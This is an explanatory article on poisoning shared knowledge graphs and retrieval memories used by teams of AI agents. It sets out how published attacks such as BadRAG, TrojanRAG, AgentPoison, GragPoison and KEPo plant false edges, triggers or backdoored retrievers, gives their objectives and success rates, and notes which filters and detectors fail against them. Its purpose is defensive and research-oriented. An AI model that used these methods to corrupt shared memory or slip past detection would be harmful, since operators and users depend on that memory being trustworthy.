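# Defending multi-agent systems against knowledge-graph poisoning

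## Shared knowledge graphs and who can write to them

A knowledge graph stores information as nodes and edges. Each node stands for a thing or a step, such as a server, a person, or the task of testing a backup. Each edge joins two nodes and names the relation between them. An edge and its two nodes form a triple, such as (restore service, requires, test backup). Teams of AI agents increasingly use a knowledge graph as shared memory. One agent records what it has learned, and the others look it up when they plan. In knowledge-graph poisoning, an attacker puts false or manipulative content into the graph to mislead agents that read it later.

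*RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a specification from the web standards consortium W3C, defines a graph as a set of triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. Asserting a triple means claiming that the relation holds, and asserting a graph means claiming this for every triple in it. Because graphs are sets, anyone can merge two of them by pooling their triples, which connects them at any node they share. This makes it easy to combine sources, but it also gives a false triple, once added, the same standing as the true ones. Software that implements the standard may check for contradictions but need not. RDF 1.2 can also record that someone claims something without asserting the claim itself, but this helps only if a system's designers use it.

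### Facts and procedures

The familiar kind of knowledge graph holds facts, such as who works where or which program calls which, but a graph can also hold procedures. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "what-is" triples from "what-to-do" triples. In its system, an edge from one step to another means that the second step may follow the first. The edge carries three short texts on when the transition applies, how to carry it out, and what to avoid. For example, one edge leads from a cash-flow forecast to a fund-raising request. It applies when the company's projected runway has dropped below a safety buffer, and its listed pitfalls include filing a second request while one is pending.

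Developers build procedural graphs because graphs of facts work poorly for planning. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, argue that scattered relations between entities do not form a coherent sequence of steps. In their alternative, each node is a goal, and the system collects a goal's prerequisites, then the prerequisites of those, until it has a chain the agent can follow. Developers often build procedural graphs from text written for human readers. *PADME* (2025), for example, describes a method that turns operating procedures, manuals and incident logs into graphs of steps and dependencies.

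In a team, the edges also coordinate handoffs between agents. *SEPM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household task in which one agent cleans cups and another puts them away. The storing agent can find a cup without knowing whether it is clean, so an edge from cleaning to storing makes it wait. Without that edge, it may follow its instructions correctly and still put away a dirty cup. This is a procedural failure, meaning a wrong, missing or misordered step that comes from what the agents read. Liu and colleagues also replaced the explicit graph with written procedures, keeping the procedural information and retrieval rules the same, and task scores fell by 17, 8 and 12 percentage points on three benchmarks. False prerequisites would therefore probably do damage, although the experiment did not test this.

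### From a written note to an action

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means looking up stored material for a query and giving it to a language model along with the query. In GraphRAG a knowledge graph, which a model has usually extracted from text, decides what the system looks up. (Microsoft's system of this kind bears the same name.) A constructed example, not a real incident, shows the path from writing to action. An operations team runs three agents on one shared graph. A reading agent takes notes from web pages, a planner draws up plans, and an executor carries them out on live servers. The graph already contains an edge from the team's internal runbook, the written procedure that engineers follow when a service fails:

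T = (restore service, requires, test backup)

The cycle starts with a writer, meaning any person, agent, tool or document whose content the graph accepts. The writer of T is the runbook. In other systems, agents do most of the writing. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) ran groups of three agents in separate Minecraft worlds. At the end of each game day, a reflector wrote up what its agent had learned, and every two days an aggregator merged these notes into a shared graph. The aggregator recorded agreement when several agents reported the same thing. It also added claims that only one agent had reported, to await corroboration.

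Next, a model extracts nodes and edges from whatever text has arrived. Bommireddy and Bommireddy (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Graph-Agentic RAG for Social Good* that an extracted edge may compress an uncertain sentence into an apparently definite relation. For example, "Operators should normally test the backup" becomes a "requires" edge, and a checker that receives only the edge cannot see the word "normally".

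The graph is usually too large to give to an agent whole, so an algorithm called a selector picks a small set of records for each query. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. The system matches the query to a few seed nodes, computes scores outward from them over the graph, and passes on only the highest-scoring records. A record may be a passage, a turn of conversation or an extracted fact. In their experiments with HippoRAG2, a widely used graph memory, the agent received five records per query.

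The planner then reads the selection as ordinary text. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) describes a graph of goals that serves at once as the stored memory, the result of the lookup and a constraint on the plan. In the example, the planner reads T and produces a plan to test the backup and then restore the service. The executor receives the plan and carries it out without consulting the graph.

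Now suppose the reading agent visits an outside page whose author wants the restore to fail. The page presents, as routine practice, the claim that a label on a snapshot (a saved copy of the system) makes testing unnecessary. Extraction yields a second edge:

F = (snapshot label, replaces, test backup)

T is unchanged, but it shares the node "test backup" with F, so a selector that starts at "restore service" and follows edges in either direction reaches F immediately after T. The planner reads that a restore needs a tested backup and that a label can replace the test, so it skips the test. The backup is broken but its label looks fine, so the executor restores it.

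### Who writes, and what a writer can change

The simplest protection would be to let only the runbook's owners write, which may be right for some graphs but defeats the purpose of most shared memories. Fei and colleagues note that the other speaker's turns in a long conversation enter the same graph as the user's, agents consolidate their memories into a common store, and tools add what they fetch. In a conversation memory with two writers, more than half of one speaker's questions needed something the other had said. Shutting out the other writer stopped the attack that Fei and colleagues were studying, but it lowered recall (the share of the relevant records that the selector finds) by 17.9 points. When Yuan and colleagues gave one group's accumulated knowledge to a new group running on a different language model, the new group survived and explored better. An error in the graph could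 presumably spread the same way.

A writer's means of access determines what it can change in the graph. Someone who publishes a web page contributes text, from which an agent or an extraction model may derive records and edges. HippoRAG2 accepts only text. Other systems accept graph structure directly. Graphiti takes a finished fact linking two entities, and LightRAG takes entities and relationships. A reference memory server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to tools and data, lets every connected agent create relations.

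Write access to the database itself goes further, because it lets a writer alter what others have put there. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied a production graph of about 42 million nodes describing a body of software. The agents' tools reached it through a shared database session without separate permissions for each user, so any authenticated session could write to the graph. One of their attacks only changed the properties of an existing node, which represented a program function, so that the function appeared to have passed a security review. Because the node's origin was genuine, a defence that checks only where a node came from would not detect the change.

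### Poisoning and its neighbours

Graph poisoning supplies false data, whereas prompt injection supplies hidden instructions that a model mistakes for commands. F contains only a false statement about backups. If the outside page had carried an order to skip the backup test, that would have been prompt injection. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns and so changes its weights. Planting F does not change the weights. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues make similar distinctions and stress that an agent with a poisoned graph can reason correctly throughout and still reach the wrong conclusion.

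Memory poisoning can overlap with model poisoning and prompt injection. *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems* (Torra and Bras-Amorós, 2026) defines memory poisoning as a malicious agent's deliberate, harmful modification of another agent's memory, which can include changes to a model's weights when the knowledge is stored there. An instruction can also be the means of poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that tells an agent to remember that its user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. The text acts as an injection once, and the stored preference then affects every later session.

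The distinction matters to a defender because a poisoned entry persists after one successful write, whereas an injected prompt works only while it is in front of the model. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software-security organisation OWASP, therefore treats memory and context poisoning as a separate risk class. Tools built to catch injection also miss much of the poisoned content. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on poisoned inputs for agent memories. The best overall, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the payloads with recognisable signs of an attack, but only 43% of those that read like legitimate content, as F does.

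### The attacker's powers and aims

A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by these and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Studies of poisoning assume quite different attackers, so their results are hard to compare without taking those differences into account.

Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot read or edit the memory, does not know which model the agent uses, and can only leave content where the agent will come across it. They exclude memories that several users share, so their figures do not carry over directly to a team's graph. The attacker in Fei and colleagues' study is a legitimate writer who can read the shared graph and adds material under its own name, but cannot edit anyone else's records. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues grant the most: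 their attacker can create nodes and edges, change properties, and delete. That attacker may be an insider, or an outsider who tricks an authorised user or compromises the process that feeds the graph. They write the clean graph as *G* = (*V*, *E*, *P*), for nodes, edges and properties, and the poisoned one as

*G′* = (*V* ∪ *V*ₚ, *E* ∪ *E*ₚ, *P′*)

where *V*ₚ and *E*ₚ are the attacker's additions and *P′* includes the altered properties. The attack succeeds if the agent concludes something different from *G′* than it would have from *G*, by reasoning that is consistent with what it read. The formula leaves out deletion, even though the attacker has that power. Deleting T could serve the saboteur as well as adding F. Planting F, however, takes only the outsider's powers, provided that the reading agent's notes go into the graph.

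The attacker's aim may be a wrong answer, a harmful action or, as with F, the disappearance of a safeguard. Often the attacker also wants everything else to look normal. Torra and Bras-Amorós set out a formal version, which they take from earlier work on poisoned agent memories. The attacker adds entries to a clean store, tied to a trigger *x*, which is a word, phrase or topic that activates the attack. For a query *q* the attacker then tries to make two probabilities high together:

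Pr(harmful action | *q* with *x*) and Pr(normal action | *q* without *x*)

BadRAG and TrojanRAG are triggered attacks of this kind. A store poisoned this way can pass ordinary tests, since few testers will happen to use the trigger. F has no secret phrase, but it also has no effect until someone asks about restoring a service or testing a backup.

### When an attack counts as successful

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, and researchers measure it at different stages of the cycle. F is written when it enters the graph, retrieved when the selector passes it to the planner, and acted on when the executor restores without a test. An attempt can fail at any of these stages. Fei and colleagues measure success mainly at retrieval, by checking whether the selected records changed. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues check whether the model accepts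 the false claim after reading it, which falls somewhere between retrieval and action.

Dash and colleagues measure how often an attack puts malicious content into an agent's memory, which they call the "attack success rate", and how often those successful writes later affect the agent's actions or output. One of their attacks plants an instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as an affirmative. Against the agent OpenClaw, 68% of attempts got into memory, but only 14% of those had any later effect, or about 9% of all attempts. Against a second agent, HERMES, the figures were 76% and 93%, or roughly 70% of all attempts. Most of the difference arises after the write, and Dash and colleagues attribute it to how the agents read their memory. HERMES loads its stored memory into every new session automatically, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides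 to. Both agents were tested with text memories, not a shared graph.

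## How BadRAG and TrojanRAG work, and what carries over to graphs

BadRAG and TrojanRAG, both from 2024, attack text-retrieval systems rather than knowledge graphs. In BadRAG, the attacker adds passages to the corpus, the collection of documents that a system searches, without changing the software. In TrojanRAG, the attacker trains the retriever, the model that matches queries to texts, and publishes it for others to download. TrojanRAG does use a knowledge graph, but only to help the attacker train the retriever.

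A text retriever turns the query *q* and every passage *p* into lists of numbers, called embeddings. It gives each passage a score, *s*(*q*, *p*), based on how closely its embedding matches the query's. The system then gives the language model the few passages with the highest scores. An attacker who wants a passage to appear only for certain queries can therefore adjust the passage until it scores well on them, or adjust the model that computes the scores.

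### BadRAG: a poisoned corpus

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can get a few passages into the corpus, for example by posting them on Wikipedia or Reddit, where others later collect them. The attacker does not know which language model will read the passages but has a full copy of the retriever, which is realistic for the many systems whose retriever is free to download. Keeping the retriever's name secret may not help much. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) showed that someone who can send queries and see the retrieved passages can work out which of several candidate embedding models a system uses.

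Earlier attacks planted passages that came up for every query, which users soon notice, or for one exact question, which fails when a user words it differently. BadRAG ties the passage to a trigger instead. Write *q* ⊕ *x* for a query *q* with the trigger *x* inserted. The attacker looks for a passage *p* that makes this quantity small:

*L*(*p*) = −mean over *q* of log [ exp *s*(*q* ⊕ *x*, *p*) / (exp *s*(*q* ⊕ *x*, *p*) + Σᵢ exp *s*(*q*ᵢ, *p*)) ]

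The sum runs over ordinary queries without the trigger. When *p* scores much higher on triggered queries than on ordinary ones, the fraction approaches 1 and *L* approaches 0. This kind of objective is called contrastive because it pulls the passage towards one group of queries and pushes it away from another. Pushing the passage away from ordinary queries makes it less likely to be retrieved for them, so the attack is harder to notice.

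A single trigger word would catch few users, so the attacker targets a whole topic. In one of the study's examples, the topic is the US Republican Party. Queries about it may mention a politician, a group of states or a slogan, and the retriever gives these quite different embeddings. One passage rarely matches them all, and a separate passage for each would require planting many passages. So the attacker creates a passage for each trigger, groups these passages by similarity, and merges each group into one passage that matches all of the group's triggers. With ten planted passages, merging raised the retrieval rate from 29.6% to 98.2%.

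In BadRAG's tests on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, a planted passage ranked first for 98.2% of queries with the trigger and 0.21% of queries without it. Those results are for Contriever, the most vulnerable retriever. With the trigger, the rate was 61.6% for the retriever ANCE and 13.9% for DPR. BadRAG describes ten passages as 0.04% of the corpus, which fits the collections of roughly 23,000 to 30,000 passages in some of its experiments. Its Natural Questions corpus holds 2.6 million passages, so ten would be about 0.0004%.

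Once the passage is retrieved, it still has to change the language model's output. One way to do this is to make the retrieved text look private, so that a model trained to protect privacy refuses to answer. On triggered queries, GPT-4's refusal rate rose from 0.01% to 74.6%, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5% of the time, which Xue and colleagues attribute to its stronger safety training.

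The attacker can also slant the model's answers by planting genuine but one-sided articles for it to draw on. The share of GPT-4's answers about Donald Trump that were negative rose from 0.22% to 72.0%, and the share for TikTok rose from 3.01% to 79.2%. Across models and topics, the rated quality of the answers fell only from 7.4 to 7.2 out of 10. This effect is harder to defend against because every statement in a planted article may be true, in which case a fact-checker would pass it.

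### TrojanRAG: a poisoned retriever

In *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains a retriever with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. The attacker uploads the retriever to a public platform for developers to install, and adds the texts the retriever should find to the accompanying database. Some triggers are meaningless letter combinations that the attacker types. Others are everyday phrases such as "Can you tell me", so an ordinary user can set off the attack without knowing it.

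BadRAG holds the retriever fixed and varies the passage. TrojanRAG varies the retriever's parameters, written θ. Each training query *q* comes with *M* texts *t* that the retriever should return and *K* unrelated texts *d*. For a clean query, the texts to return are the right ones, and for a triggered query they are the attacker's. The loss for one query is

*L*(θ) = −(1/*M*) Σₘ log [ exp(*s*(*q*, *t*ₘ)/α) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*q*, *d*ₖ)/α) ]

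where α controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The attacker then minimises a joint objective:

*R*(θ) = *R*_clean(θ) + Σᵢ *R*ᵢ(θ)

The first term is the loss on clean queries, and each *R*ᵢ is the loss on queries with the *i*-th trigger. Without the first term, the retriever would be useless and nobody would keep it. Cheng and colleagues give each kind of question its own target to stop the triggers from interfering with one another. Every triggered "who" question leads to the same name, and every triggered "where" question leads to the same country.

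The attacker uses a language model to extract a knowledge-graph triple from each training query, its answer and its texts, such as (China, hosts, next Olympic Games) for a false answer. The attacker then adds the triple to the material that the retriever should match with that query. A triple states the link between question and answer without surrounding prose, which gives the retriever a clearer target. In a test, adding the triples improved retrieval on both clean and poisoned queries.

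Cheng and colleagues measured success by how often the attacker's answer appeared in the model's response. With Vicuna, a small open model, the rate on Natural Questions was 5% with a clean retriever, 90% with the attacker's own triggers and 89% with everyday phrases. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the rate rose from 4.3% to 75.0% with the attacker's own triggers and 60.9% with everyday phrases. Performance on clean queries mostly changed by only a few points. Vicuna's correct answers on Natural Questions went from 42.0% to 39.3% with one kind of trigger and to 43.8% with the other. The largest drop was on a sentiment test, where ChatGLM fell from 97.1% to 85.9%.

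TrojanRAG needs more planted text than BadRAG does. For HotpotQA, the attacker added 8,780 texts to a database of 1.2 million, or about 0.7%.

### AgentPoison: from answers to actions

A successful attack on a question-answering system produces a wrong or missing answer. AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents, so it can also cause harmful actions. The agents keep a memory of past tasks and their solutions, look up the tasks most similar to a new one, and use those solutions as examples. The attacker adds a few false examples that contain a trigger and lead to a harmful action, such as a driving agent stopping suddenly or an agent deleting a patient's data. This is closer to poisoning a procedure than BadRAG or TrojanRAG is, although the memories are lists of text examples, not graphs.

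AgentPoison mainly adjusts the trigger. The attacker searches for a phrase that moves any query containing it into a small region of the embedding space, away from normal queries, where the planted examples lie. The attack then works with only 20 planted examples among about 23,000 driving memories, or two among about 700 for an agent that handles health records. Even with one planted example, the retrieval rate averaged 62%. However, the attacker has to get the phrase into the agent's instructions, whereas people mention BadRAG's topics without any prompting.

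Chen and colleagues report the stages separately. On average, every retrieved example was poisoned in 81.2% of triggered tests. When this happened, the agent chose the target action 59.4% of the time. The intended harm to the environment occurred in 62.6% of triggered tests, more than the product of the first two figures (48%). In one health-record setup, the agent produced the exact target action in only 21.5% of cases, but the harm occurred in 65.6%. A monitor that looks only for the expected bad action could therefore miss much of the damage. Accuracy on normal tasks fell by an average of 0.74 points.

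### What later tests found

All these results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and the second and third generations of Llama. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reran BadRAG and AgentPoison as attacks that make a question-answering system refuse to answer. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time and BadRAG 35%. Phantom, which *CleanBase* (2026) describes as another attack that ties a planted passage to a trigger, caused no refusals on any of the five original question sets.

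Changing the model made little difference to AgentPoison, which reached at least 98% on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. BadRAG ranged from 30% on Claude to 68% on Gemini. These were leading models in early 2025, but stronger ones have replaced them, so the exact rates are dated too. The scoring rule may explain part of BadRAG's decline. Xue and colleagues used the dot product, which depends on the length of an embedding, while Zhang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which considers only its direction. In the later tests, the dot product was easier to exploit.

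An attack can fail even when the system always retrieves the poisoned passages. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the system retrieved AgentPoison's passages every time but never gave the refusal they were meant to cause.

The contents of the corpus mattered more than the choice of model. In the original Natural Questions corpus, a typical query retrieves only one correct text in its top five results. When Zhang and colleagues added many more correct texts, AgentPoison's success fell from 99% to 5% and BadRAG's from 35% to 1%. A graph of procedures is probably closer to the original corpus, because a safeguard may depend on a single edge, as the backup test depends on T.

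Zhang and colleagues left TrojanRAG out, arguing that attackers often cannot modify a retriever, especially a closed or publicly trusted one. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) disagree in *Backdoor in the Loop*, pointing out that developers commonly download a retriever because training one is expensive, while a curated corpus may be closed to outsiders. Their attacker supplies only the retriever and adds nothing to the corpus.

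Xu and colleagues tested this on search agents, which issue several queries before answering, using Contriever and a version of the retriever E5 tuned for such agents. On triggered questions, the retriever promotes irrelevant passages and demotes useful ones. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower on triggered questions than on clean ones with the same retriever. On clean questions, the backdoor changed F1 by at most 1.92 points. Repeated searching did not protect the agent, because the system attached the user's original question, including the trigger, to every new query. The researchers also kept a chosen, genuine document in the results across searches, made agents search for longer than necessary, and showed that an attacker can make such a retriever harder for existing detectors to recognise.

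### What matters for a graph defence

These experiments all used text, so their success rates do not transfer to graphs. A graph may weaken BadRAG, since turning a passage into nodes and edges could destroy the wording that made it match the trigger. But an attacker may not need special wording in a graph, because F reaches the planner by sharing a node with T. Getting a false edge past graph construction is a separate problem. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* that many published attacks assume full access to the retriever or language model, and that it is uncertain how well they work without it. AgentPoison's triggers did carry over to other retrievers, including a closed one from OpenAI.

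The attacks' conditional design carries over to graphs more clearly than their numbers do, and F has the same design. Suppose one query in 10,000 activates a planted entry. A test of 1,000 random queries then has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and a 95% chance of activating it at least once would take about 30,000 queries. Testers do better to run the rare, dangerous procedures on purpose, which would expose F but not an entry triggered by a secret phrase.

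These attacks also need few poisoned entries. BadRAG used ten passages and AgentPoison sometimes one or two examples, so limiting how much each writer may add would not stop them. Average performance would not reveal them either. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that agents with backdoors from their own training also stayed close to clean agents in task success on two benchmarks. If the trigger is rare, a defence that learns from failed actions will have very few failures to learn from.

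### Why the two attacks need different defences

Tran and colleagues separate attacks that plant documents in a finished system, such as AgentPoison, from those that build the trigger into a model during training, such as TrojanRAG. BadRAG is the first kind. The two kinds leave evidence in different places for a defender to find.

Poisoning a corpus leaves entries that a defender can find. Each planted passage or edge has a writer, a date and a source, and if the store records them, a defender who discovers one bad entry can look up everything else from the same writer. Some filters also work when the system reads the entries. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a defence called TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system answers, cut AgentPoison's success from 99% to 2% and BadRAG's from 35% to 1%. Filters based on odd wording or unusual embeddings had almost no effect.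 *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defensive effort goes into injection attacks, with less going into poisoning.

A backdoored retriever can mislead the agents even when every record in the store is correct. Suppose the operations team's selector uses a downloaded embedding model to match each query to its starting nodes. When a query contains the trigger, a backdoored model could start the search in the wrong part of the graph, so that T never reaches the planner. The plan would then omit the backup test although the graph contains no false edge, and an investigator who traced the plan back to its records would find only genuine ones. None of these studies tried this on a graph, but the matching step is the same kind of operation that Xu and colleagues corrupted.

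The language model that reads the retrieved documents can also carry a backdoor. In *RAGLeak* (2026), the attacker supplies that model, and a query containing the trigger makes it disclose the private documents that an uncompromised retriever has found.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What records of who wrote each entry can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAG | The corpus | Where the planted passages came from |
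| AgentPoison | The agent's memory, plus a trigger in the query | Where the planted examples came from |
| TrojanRAG | The retriever and the database | Where the planted texts came from, but not the backdoor |
| Xu and colleagues | The retriever | Nothing wrong |
| *RAGLeak* | The language model | Nothing wrong |

Deleting the texts planted for TrojanRAG removes the attack's current targets but leaves the compromised retriever in place. The defender has to check the retriever's supply chain: who trained it, on what data, and whether the installed file is the one they released. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that this is harder than checking a memory because nobody can inspect a model's weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. It recommends signing and recording both weights and training data so that a platform can verify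 which version it runs.

Common practice falls short of that. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that researchers uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, the largest platform for open models, and its security scans raised no warning. The poison was in a text template packaged with each model, not in the weights, but the scans look for malware and unsafe files, so they would be unlikely to detect a retriever that ranks the wrong passage first. The study also found that people redistribute models in GGUF, the file format it tested, without signatures or a record of who has handled them.

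A signature wouldn't protect against TrojanRAG, because it only shows that a file is what its publisher released, and in TrojanRAG the publisher is the attacker. A team could also run a second retriever from an unrelated source on live queries and investigate when the two return very different records. Unlike a test before installation, this comparison would include the trigger whenever someone used it. It would require an extra lookup per query, and the team would have to work out how much the results of two clean retrievers normally differ.

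## How false nodes and edges get into a graph

An attacker could get the false edge F, which lets a snapshot label replace the backup test, into the operations team's graph in several ways. The attacker can publish text and wait for a model to extract F from it, insert F directly if the graph accepts edits, or lead an agent to record F as something it has learned. Whether the attack works depends largely on how the system handles the attacker's material along the way.

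### Text that a model turns into a graph

An outsider can most easily poison a graph by publishing text, but passages written to fool an ordinary text-retrieval system work less well once a model has turned them into a graph. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants several short passages for each target question, each pairing the question with a wrong answer. The test used four sets of about 300 questions, covering geography, medicine, cyber-security and general knowledge (from a collection called MuSiQue). Every question required combining several facts. When the system stored passages as plain text, 70% to 97% of the answers were wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, 58% to 68% were wrong for Microsoft's GraphRAG and 57% to 63% for LightRAG.

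Liang and colleagues give several reasons for the drop. The extraction model may leave out the false claim, and when it reads true and false text together, it tends to follow the true version. It also paraphrases or cuts wording an attacker has tuned to match a query, which BadRAG relies on. If the false relation does get into the graph, GraphRAG favours relations whose nodes have many edges (a high degree), and a newly invented node has few. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *KEPo* that planted passages tend to form small clusters with no links to the rest of the graph, so the selector ranks them low. A bare command to ignore previous instructions contains no meaningful entities or relations, so it usually doesn't enter the graph.

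An attacker can get around these obstacles by building on what the graph already contains. GragPoison, the attack that Liang and colleagues designed for graphs, falsifies a relation that several answers depend on. In their example, one user asks how to detect the malware Stuxnet and another asks how to mitigate it. Both answers depend on the technique Stuxnet uses, which the graph records as (Stuxnet, uses, DLL injection). A competing edge, (Stuxnet, uses, process hollowing), can make both answers wrong.

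The GragPoison attacker can't see the graph, so they use a language model to infer from the target questions which relations the answers probably depend on. They then choose the relations that affect the most questions. With GPT-4o, each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. The planted text presents the false relation as a replacement for the true one, so the two don't seem to conflict. It also connects the false node to supporting nodes, which raises the false node's degree. Adding three supporting relations where there had been none raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points.

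With GPT-4o writing the planted text, GragPoison succeeded on 76% to 96% of questions and used 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. With Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, it succeeded on 59% to 97%. These rates include any wrong answer, even one the system might have given without an attack. When Liang and colleagues required a particular wrong answer, the rates were still 74% to 95%, so ordinary mistakes probably explain little of the result. The 98% in the study's abstract comes from tests in which the attacker knew the part of the graph behind each question.

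A defender could use the same calculation to decide what to protect. The team could use query logs to find the edges that the largest number of plans depend on, and check those first. T, the edge that requires a backup test, would probably rank near the top, since every plan to restore a service depends on it.

### Invented histories

KEPo, an attack by Chen and colleagues, goes further by inventing a history for the falsehood. The planted text describes an earlier state of the subject, then the true fact, then a change, and finally the falsehood as the latest development. For F, the text might state that teams once tested every backup, that snapshot labels then became more reliable, and that labels have now replaced the test. Because the text repeats T's content, extraction connects F to T's nodes. A model that gives more weight to newer information will then choose F.

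Chen and colleagues explain the effect with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a new text *Y* after reading a known text *X*:

C-PPL(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*)^(−1/|*Y*|)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to *Y*, and |*Y*| is the length of *Y* in tokens, the word pieces that models process. A claim that contradicts a known fact has a low probability and therefore a high perplexity. When the same claim follows a suitable story, it reads as the natural ending, so only the story has to be plausible. The derivation assumes that the ending becomes nearly certain, and part of the predicted reduction in perplexity comes from averaging over a longer text.

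Experiments give better evidence that the invented history, meaning the steps added before and after the true fact, helps the attack succeed. GraphRAG systems offer a local search, which starts from nodes or edges that match the query, and a global search, which ranks summaries of whole clusters of nodes. On LightRAG, with questions about old novels, KEPo succeeded 63.3% of the time in local search and 50.7% in global search. Without the invented history, the rates fell to 36.6% and 29.3%.

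Chen and colleagues ran KEPo on the novels, cancer-treatment guidelines and MuSiQue, planting one text per question. They counted an attack as successful only when the system gave the attacker's chosen answer without contradicting it. The table shows averages over the three question sets.

| System | Local search | Global search |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG (a simplified version) | 72.2% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG | 65.3% | 50.3% |
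| HippoRAG2 (one search mode) | 61.7% | |
| Plain text retrieval (one search mode) | 79.8% | |

Changing the model that wrote the answers made little difference. Across Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4 and two small open models, local-search success on LightRAG stayed between 57% and 76%. The planted material also did not have to rank first. On the medical questions, it was LightRAG's top local result only 5% of the time but in the top ten 69% of the time.

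Chen and colleagues also reran GragPoison and got much weaker results than Liang and colleagues had reported. In the rerun, the attack averaged 54% in GraphRAG's local search and 11% in its global search. Chen and colleagues had rebuilt the attack from its description and gave it one text per target, while the original planted several. On MuSiQue, which both studies used, the rebuilt attack still reached 80% in local search, compared with 89% for the original, so much of the gap seems to come from the other question sets and the search mode. The local-search figures are probably more relevant to a planner that starts at "restore service" and follows its edges.

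### Defences against planted text

Liang and colleagues tested several defences against GragPoison. Rewording the user's query lowered the attack's success rate by at most 3 points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 6. Generating three answers and comparing the reasoning behind them stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geographic and medical questions but was ineffective on the cyber-security ones. A filter for text with unusual perplexity did little better than chance at detecting poisoned text written by GPT-4o.

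Chen and colleagues tested three defences against the KEPo attack: rewording the query, adding a system instruction that overrides planted commands, and scanning for suspicious patterns. Each lowered the attack's success by less than one point. Two of these defences target commands, but KEPo's text contains none and reads like an ordinary update.

Information about sources helped much more. When Liang and colleagues gave every passage a trust score, 5 out of 5 for genuine text and 3 out of 5 for questionable sources, GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The researchers already knew which passages they had planted, so the result shows how much correct scores can help. A real team would still need a way to assign them.

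### Small edits to trusted text

An attacker may not need to add documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can change a few words in a source the system already trusts, such as a Wikipedia page.

Their targeted attack, TKPA, looks for a cluster of nodes where a small change will have a large effect. It gives each cluster that contains the target entity a vulnerability score:

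*V* = (1 + *D*)(1 + *C*) / log(1 + length of the cluster's summary)

*D* is the entity's degree centrality, based on how many edges it has within the cluster. *C* is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. A well-connected entity in a cluster with a short summary scores highest. A language model then rewrites a few passages about that entity and its neighbours.

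Wen and colleagues tested TKPA on *The Little Prince* and on Wikipedia's pages about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble, using GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs. The attack produced the intended wrong answer for 93.1%, 89.5% and 91.2% of the targeted questions, respectively. The edits averaged 0.16% to 0.81% of each text, and the smallest changed 48 words, or less than 0.06%. Rewriting three passages instead of one raised the success rate from 56% to 91%. The test used only 20 to 30 questions per document, and each graph came from a single document, so no second source could contradict the edits, as one might in a larger collection.

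Wen and colleagues say the attacker has no access to the finished graph, yet TKPA's score depends on the graph's clusters and edges. The attacker would therefore have to build a similar graph from the same text. Chen and colleagues left TKPA out of their comparison because it requires full access to the database.

A second attack by Wen and colleagues, UKPA, damages the whole graph without inserting a specific false claim. A model building a graph uses pronouns and other referring words to recognise that separate mentions concern the same thing. UKPA makes some of these words slightly vaguer, so the model creates several nodes where there should be one. In the runbook, changing "the backup" to "the copy" might leave the backup test attached to a node that isn't connected to the restore procedure. T would then be missing or useless, even though nobody had added a false edge.

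UKPA changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian war, less than 0.05% of each text. Answer accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms lowered it only to 85% on both. GraphRAG's graph of the Wikipedia page shrank only from 347 nodes to 327, but it kept just 28% of its original edges. Some of that loss may be normal variation, since a model can extract different edges from the same text on each run, and Wen and colleagues did not report how much two graphs of the unchanged page would differ. Normal variation is less likely to explain the fall in accuracy, because swapping in synonyms lowered accuracy much less.

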